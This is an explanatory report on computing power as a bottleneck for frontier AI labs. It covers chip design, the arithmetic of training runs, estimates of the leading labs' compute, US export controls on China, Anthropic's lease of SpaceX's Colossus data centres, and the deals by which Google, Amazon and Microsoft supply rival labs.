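# Computing power as a bottleneck in frontier AI: capacity sold between rival labs, and whether Chinese labs can reach the frontier

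## What computing power a frontier lab needs, and who owns it

Compute means either the computing power available to a developer or the total number of operations that a task, such as training a model, takes. Computing power comes from AI chips, which are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. It is one of the most important inputs to a new AI model, and it is scarce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most of the major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can buy. Epoch AI is a research organisation that uses financial filings, power figures and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips exist and who has them. Many of the public figures on compute are its estimates, and they have wide margins of error.

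A shortage of computing power has pushed some frontier labs (those with the most capable models at a given date) to rent capacity from companies that sell rival models. It has also given the United States leverage over China, because American companies design most of the best chips and the US government has influence over the few suppliers that make them. Whether Chinese labs can still reach the frontier depends partly on how much computing power a frontier model takes and on what else a lab needs its chips for.

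### What an AI chip does

Training and running an AI model both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The individual calculations are simple and most don't depend on one another, so a machine that does thousands at once finishes sooner than one that does a few very quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images for games, can do thousands at once.

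*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of a modern GPU from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. The chip is divided into processing blocks, each with many small cores that carry out the same instruction on different data at each clock tick. Since 2017 the blocks have also contained "tensor cores", circuits that process a whole small matrix at once. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which took 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick. Later versions handle bigger matrices. The term "AI chip" also covers Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, which are not GPUs but do the same job.

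The cores sit idle when data doesn't reach them in time, so an AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor with a very wide connection to it. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took well over three years to double. Because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a chip's advertised speed has become a poorer guide to how much work it will do.

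### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers count the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and they rate a chip in FLOP per second. The total for a training run follows from four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware failures force the run to restart.

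The industry still measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 with a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) would perform 100,000 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78×10⁶, or about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one H100 more than 24,000 years at the same utilisation.

That is why thousands of chips have to work on one model. Each takes a share of the training data or a slice of the model itself, and they keep exchanging results, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. For example, the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower connections. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that H800s ran at only 15 to 35% of their peak when estimating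 the cost of models from Chinese labs. At 25% of peak instead of 40%, the same 100,000 chips deliver about 1.9×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Denain and Wu assumed even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips spend so much of the time generating text.

The worked example is close to a real case. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It estimates that GPT-4o, the 2024 model behind much of ChatGPT's use, took 1×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, at most a sixth of the example's total. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour in that period, so the example's 216 million chip-hours would cost roughly $430 million.

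### Experiments, final runs and customers

A sum of that size covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, though people often quote it as the cost of a frontier model. Before that run, a lab spends months running smaller experiments, generating artificial training data and training models it never releases. After the release, the lab needs chips for inference, which means running the model for users. All of this work competes for the same hardware.

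OpenAI's compute spending is best documented for 2024. Epoch AI used press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. The $5 billion figure depends partly on an assumption. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion as one year's share of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion. The documents also dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

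The final runs of the models that OpenAI released took about $500 million of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu later did the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Their share of the operations performed is probably higher, because final runs keep the chips busier than experiments do.

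The split matters for anyone trying to catch up. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns from the leader can skip much of the search. It might read the leader's papers, train on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or just know that something is possible. A follower should therefore use a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video model, Hailuo, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies.

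Newer figures show a larger share for inference at OpenAI, whose 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, inference's share has if anything fallen. For 2025, Epoch AI counted $4.1 billion for training and about $2.7 billion for inference, which it derived from a reported profit margin. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion over the same period, according to the prospectus for its share sale, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates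 that less than a third of that compute spending went on serving customers.

So Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold without crowding out research, at least measured by spending. Companies account for these figures differently, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. But inference doesn't take much more than half at any of them. A lab with too few chips must either run fewer experiments, which slows down its next model, or cut inference, which means turning away the customers who pay for the chips.

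### How much the leading labs have

Labs use several generations and makes of chip, so comparing their fleets requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's highest speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the same method but warns that it ignores memory and software. Leaving these out can change the results considerably. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times by an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips.

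With that caution, these are Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading American labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
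| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The order of the top two is unknown because Google does not disclose how much of its hardware goes to DeepMind. OpenAI's growth is clearer because it has published its power capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, its computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years.

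The worked example's cluster of 100,000 H100s is under 6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could in principle do a final training run on a cluster that size, but it would have little left for experiments or customers during the run.

### From design to electricity

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC then joins to the processor in a single package. This packaging step is delicate, requires separate factories and has its own shortages. (US controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate supply chain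 for its Ascend chips.) The finished chips go into data centres, where each draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts and can't run without it.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and the slowest step has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and during 2025 the shortage moved to HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. When processors run short, AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Almost nobody else buys HBM, so more of it has to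 come from new production lines, which helps explain why the shortage moved there.

HBM is still the most likely limit in late 2026. This judgement rests on Epoch AI's May 2026 forecast that the shortage would last through 2027. At the time, all three suppliers were effectively sold out, and customers were reportedly offering to pay for SK Hynix's new lines. Total demand for memory is growing, and so is the amount each chip uses. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200. By the end of 2025, two-thirds of the four designers' component spending went on memory. Capacity to make advanced processors is likely to run short next, as Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI chips take up a larger share of those factories.

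The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, Google's partner in making the TPU, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. The shortage persists because demand has grown faster than supply.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

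Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers because they run cloud data centres on the largest scale. Google owned the most, mainly because of its own TPUs.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. xAI was the exception among independent labs. It owned most of its compute before SpaceX bought the company, and SpaceX now rents out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The hyperscalers use only part of their compute for frontier models. Google and Meta also need chips for recommendation systems, and Google needs them for its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied labs together had access to less than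 half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A growing lab can therefore bid for more capacity, but much of it belongs to companies that sell their own models.

Computing power is just as concentrated by location. *Geopolitics of AI*, published by Epoch AI, estimates from customs records and other data that, as of October 2026, about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share has been rising. *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter from Banyan Hill, uses the same data to put it at 60 to 63% between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter adds that China received 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip that reached China was much less powerful than the average elsewhere.

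*Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, credits US firms with 96% of global compute capacity at the end of 2025. The figure counts capacity by who designed the chips, adding together the shares of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, so the figure doesn't measure who owns them or where they are. Even figures for where chips are located are an imperfect guide to what Chinese labs can use, because a lab in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia.

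### The export controls of 2022 to 2024

American policy accounts for some of China's small share. The US had earlier restricted particular Chinese companies and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 it extended its controls to advanced AI chips, and it tightened them in 2023, according to Epoch AI's summary. It also worked with the Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important foreign toolmakers, to keep critical chipmaking machines out of China. At the end of 2024, further controls cut off China's supply of HBM. China had been a major buyer, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, just before the cutoff.

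The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a licence using total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so TPP is much the same at 8 bits and a seller gains nothing by quoting a different precision. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP takes no account of memory. BIS's thresholds were strict for most of this period and after. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before the US loosened its rules. But these controls applied to shipping hardware. The US did not restrict the renting of advanced chips in data centres outside China until November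 2026, with the rule that ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes.

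## Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus data centre

American labs also rent chips when they run short. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Earlier that year SpaceX had bought Musk's AI lab, xAI, along with the data centres xAI had built for Grok, xAI's rival to Anthropic's Claude. In February, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil".

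### The shortage in early 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the rental at a developer conference on the day it was announced. In remarks quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, he said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10 times. At those rates, business would roughly triple in a quarter, compared with a planned increase to about 1.8 times its starting level. By the end of March, then, Anthropic had perhaps 70% more business than it had planned for, which is a lot to absorb when new data centres take so long to build.

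Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool that the average developer using it ran for at least 20 hours a week. Customers faced outages and usage limits because computing power was short. Anthropic capped subscribers' usage in any five-hour period, tightened the cap at peak hours, and began to shift towards charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*.

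Anthropic had already signed larger deals with cloud companies, but Amazon's next gigawatt was due over the rest of 2026 and Google's capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027. Colossus 1 was already built, and Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have access within the month to more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each GPU counts as at least one H100, the lease added nearly a fifth to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using in December 2025.

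### The terms and the price per hour

SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online, and either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline, but the exit clause means Anthropic had not committed to paying all of it.

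By then the lease also covered Colossus 2. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, announced that the company would use a growing number of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips there during June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, put the total at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites and specified that neither side could give notice in the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with the ones Anthropic filed later.

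A month has about 730 hours, so the price per GPU-hour depends on which count of chips goes into the sum:

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $7.78

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27

The higher price is an upper bound because it attributes the whole fee to Colossus 1, although part of it pays for chips at Colossus 2. Even $5.27 overstates the price of the GPUs alone, because the fee also covers CPUs, storage and networking.

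Both prices are well above the $2 or so an hour that an H100 cost to rent in early 2025. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, since the fleet includes H200s and GB200s, and a GB200 provides more computing power than an H100. The rest probably reflects scarcity and the short commitment. Anthropic could afford a high price. The half-year figures in its prospectus show about $1.80 of revenue for every dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, including research.

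### Why SpaceX rents to a rival

SpaceX had chips that it wasn't using. In the S-1 it described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into".

It is less certain how much capacity was idle, because the two reported figures may measure different things. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, The New York Times reported that xAI used less than half of Colossus's computing capacity in 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was getting only 11% of its chips' potential. When Axios repeated that number in May, it warned that the cause could be weak demand, inefficient use, or both. If 11% is a share of peak speed averaged over every chip, the two reports are compatible, because chips running half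 the time at 22% of peak speed would average 11%. An average of 11% would be poor, but it wouldn't mean that 89% of the chips were switched off, since no lab gets close to 100%.

Colossus 1 was also awkward to use for training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The site holds at least three kinds of Nvidia chip. In a large training run, fast chips have to wait for slow ones, and a slow link between buildings delays the whole run. These problems affect inference much less, because a small group of similar chips can answer a user's request without waiting for the rest of the site. A data centre that is poorly suited to training Grok can therefore still run Claude well.

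Musk wrote that he was happy to lease Colossus 1 because his lab "had already moved training to Colossus 2", a remark quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. According to the S-1, Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 in May, but within weeks Anthropic was using part of that site too.

SpaceX's AI division made an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent came to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what the division had been earning from other sources. Axios adds that the lease spared SpaceX from writing down billions of dollars of unused chips just before investors looked at its accounts for the share sale in June.

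Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and their quarrel may have made Anthropic, OpenAI's largest competitor, a more attractive tenant. But the idle chips and the approaching share sale would be enough on their own to explain the deal.

### What the capacity did for Anthropic

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans, removed the peak-hours reduction for individual subscribers, and raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models through their own software. Anthropic attributed these changes to its other recent deals as well as SpaceX's capacity, and the new limits took effect before all of Colossus 1 was available.

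Anthropic planned to use the rented chips mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive. Moving customers' requests to Colossus would still have helped its research from May onwards, by freeing chips elsewhere for experiments and training.

### A larger contract, and a second tenant

The two companies changed the contract several times between May and October. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic put the contract's maximum value at $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026, in Chinese). In the public version of 26 October, Anthropic put it at $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December, and to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from then on. That is twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

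Google also agreed in June to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI compute than any other company. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). That works out at about $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than double Anthropic's price in June. Newer chips may account for much of the difference, but Google was still willing to pay a lot for extra capacity. The New York Times reported a lower figure of about $800 million a month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* reports that Google may accept less capacity for a lower fee if SpaceX misses its delivery targets, which could explain the gap.

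| Contract | Monthly fee at full delivery | Maximum total | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $44–46 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | Early April and late May 2027, for two agreements |
| Google, terms of June 2026 | $920 million | About $30 billion | About the end of March 2027 |

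SpaceX's AI division, which collects these rents, brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, 51.9% of the company's revenue, and made an operating profit of $431 million, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, attributes more than half of SpaceX's income to the two tenants. That share is too high for the third quarter, because the division also sells Grok and the programming tool Cursor, and Google's monthly fee only started in October. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic on 29 October, citing a person familiar with the matter. Cape Fear Advisors note that the sum fits, since it comes to about $1.68 billion a month, between the June fee and the one due in December.

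### Who depends on whom

The exit clause lets a competitor end Anthropic's access to the data centre. At a New York Times conference on 18 November, Musk said he would end the contracts if he felt that Anthropic was doing "something really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. He might also want the chips back for Grok. In May he wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Ninety days is very little time to replace several hundred thousand GPUs. The October terms give Anthropic some protection, since neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

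Anthropic is also helping to pay for a competitor's hardware. The $5 billion it apparently paid in the third quarter equals about 30% of what SpaceX's AI division spent on capital investment in that period. Tesla Mag reports that Anthropic still owns its models and data under the contract, but it doesn't physically control the machines in SpaceX's buildings that run Claude.

SpaceX has come to rely on Anthropic's money. In late May the SEC's staff asked whether it should have filed the contracts publicly, as companies must when their business is "substantially dependent" on a contract. SpaceX replied that it was not dependent on them, because either side could leave at short notice and it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. Given the shortage, SpaceX was probably right about the chips, but finding another tenant to replace a third of its revenue within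 90 days would still be hard.

By November, Anthropic and SpaceX were giving different accounts of whether the rental would continue. Anthropic's executives had reportedly told analysts that they would not extend it past the middle of 2027, according to the Serbian site Naslovi.net in *Musk* (2026). Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but he predicted the opposite. He then said at the conference that the "highest probability outcome" was that Anthropic would want another 10 gigawatts. Amodei has said that he is satisfied with the rented capacity and wants to continue, according to the Turkish outlet TGRT Haber in *Elon Musk itiraf etti*.

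No contract for the 10 gigawatts had appeared by late November. That is about six times the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX reported having at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Musk has a reason to talk up demand, because he expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027 and will need someone to use it. Anthropic was about to sell its own shares, so it had a reason to reassure investors that it could get out of an expensive lease. Both accounts may be true. Musk said Anthropic had to plan for a worst case in which severe limits on AI left it unable to use the capacity, and a right to exit early is valuable in that case.

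Anthropic is looking for more control over its hardware. It has begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that other companies operate for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

### Whether SpaceX has left the race

In August Musk temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", the New York Times reported in November. He told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores and that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. SpaceX dropped its AI companions in September. In November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and the head of the AI division, Mike Nicolls, told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the newspaper that SpaceX earns substantially more from renting out chips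 than from Grok.

Most of this evidence is equally consistent with SpaceX still trying to improve its own models. The chat name could be a taunt meant to make engineers work harder, and a company that had given up on its models would have little reason to threaten people over wasted GPUs. SpaceX moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla, to work on Grok's core abilities, which looks more like concentrating on the main model than abandoning it. SpaceX also told investors that it had enough capacity to train and run its own models as well as serve its tenants.

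The division's $16.4 billion of capital investment in the third quarter shows that SpaceX is buying chips rapidly, but those chips could be for Anthropic and Google.

So SpaceX may still be competing despite the leases. The leases do show that a shortage of chips wasn't what had held Grok back, at least in 2025, when much of Colossus sat idle.

The leases make it more expensive for SpaceX to catch up, because it could now rent out every chip it uses for Grok. At the price Anthropic was paying in June, a 90-day training run on 100,000 GPUs would cost SpaceX about $1.1 billion in lost rent.

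## Cloud companies that supply the labs they compete with

SpaceX began renting out computing power because Grok was not using all of its chips. Google has no such surplus, yet it also supplies Anthropic. It trains Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, and rents out its TPUs through Google Cloud. It also rents cloud capacity to OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models and supply both Anthropic and OpenAI.

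### Google's TPU sales to Anthropic

On 23 October 2025 Anthropic and Google announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs. Google Cloud (2025) valued the agreement at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic had already been using TPUs for several years. In Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, attributed the larger order to the chips' efficiency and value for money.

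Within six months Anthropic needed more capacity, and on 6 April 2026 it agreed to take several gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Some will come through Google Cloud and the rest through Broadcom, according to Google Cloud (2026). In a securities filing, Broadcom put its part at about 3.5 gigawatts and said that Anthropic's use of it depended on continued commercial success, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*.

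Later that month Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google Cloud also promised 5 gigawatts over five years, with the possibility of more, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google’s $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal*. The April agreements may overlap, so adding their gigawatts together could count the same capacity twice. The 5 gigawatts alone is more than two and a half times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

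Anthropic can leave the SpaceX lease at 90 days' notice, but it has to pay Google a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic's draft prospectus put that minimum at $111.1 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that the commitment had grown to $121.3 billion by November. Anthropic also owed about $161.2 billion on equipment leases connected with Broadcom, most of which it can't cancel.

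These terms put much of the risk of weak demand on Anthropic, but Google has taken on some too. By July 2026 it had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a way to sell TPUs. A developer that wants to build a data centre for a young AI company may struggle to borrow, because lenders doubt the tenant can pay rent for many years. If Google promises to pay when the tenant can't, the loan becomes much safer and Google gets another data centre for its chips.

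Google also owns part of Anthropic, its customer. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, leaving Google with 13.7% of the company and Amazon with 14.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. So when a business chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but gets some of the money back through the rent Anthropic pays and the value of its stake in Anthropic.

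### Amazon's and Microsoft's contracts

Amazon has been Anthropic's main training partner for longer. It had invested $8 billion by October 2025 and added $5 billion in April 2026, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). Much of its early investment was in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Some convert at about $2.09 a share, one-fortieth of the offer price. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, it would own 23.8% of Anthropic.

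Microsoft is similarly both OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, calculates from an OpenAI income statement that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. In November 2025 Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which in turn committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

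The table lists these contracts alongside Google's. The amounts for Anthropic are minimum commitments from its prospectus, and those for OpenAI are the amounts the companies announced in autumn 2025. The 5-gigawatt figure for Amazon comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

| Seller | Buyer | Main chips | Size | Start | Seller's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
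| Google | Anthropic | Google TPU | $121.3 billion; 5 gigawatts over five years | April 2026 | Gemini |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | $110 billion; up to 5 gigawatts | May 2026 | Nova |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | $38 billion, as first announced | November 2025 | Nova |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | $250 billion | October 2025 | MAI |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | $44.9 billion | November 2026 | MAI |

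The contracts run for different lengths of time, so the totals don't show who supplies the most in any one year.

Using several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. It trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it can move some work if one supplier raises its price. But this requires another supplier to have spare capacity, which is often unavailable during a shortage.

### How Google divides its chips

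Google's own lab, Google DeepMind, needs the same TPUs that Google sells, as do Google's search business and its other cloud customers. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026).

Google makes most of these choices years in advance. Each business makes a long-term plan based on its expected demand and existing contracts, and Google orders chips and builds data centres to match. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an autumn 2026 interview that Google's compute at the time resulted from decisions he made in 2024. In the same interview, reported in Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*, he said it would be "incredibly difficult" to find capacity for a commercial customer who wanted it in 2027.

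Pichai said that Google puts DeepMind's compute needs first so that it can stay at the frontier, and that Google Cloud gives up some short-term revenue as a result. He didn't say how much, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. Google Cloud's revenue still rose 82% year over year to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at the end of June it had about $513.9 billion of undelivered contracted work. Anthropic's minimum commitment in the draft prospectus equals more than a fifth of that backlog.

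Current and former Google employees told the Los Angeles Times that they sometimes felt they were losing compute to paying customers. One of them, Andrew Dai, left after concluding that he couldn't get enough computing power at Google for a project to improve how models understand images. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models, but less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project. He soon left for OpenAI, according to Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

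Both accounts can be true if the shortage falls on research outside the main Gemini effort. Google has promised capacity to its large customers by contract, and Pichai has promised it to Gemini, but exploratory projects have no such promise. In that case, selling TPUs to Anthropic means Google does less long-term research, a loss that is hard to measure and may not matter for years, while the core of Gemini gets the capacity it needs.

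A customer that wants more than its contract provides is in a weaker position. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if they reduced its compute or raised the price. Google has strong financial reasons not to do that to a company it part-owns, but it could favour Gemini without breaking a contract by giving its own lab first use of new chips or declining to sell Anthropic more.

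### Nvidia as supplier and investor

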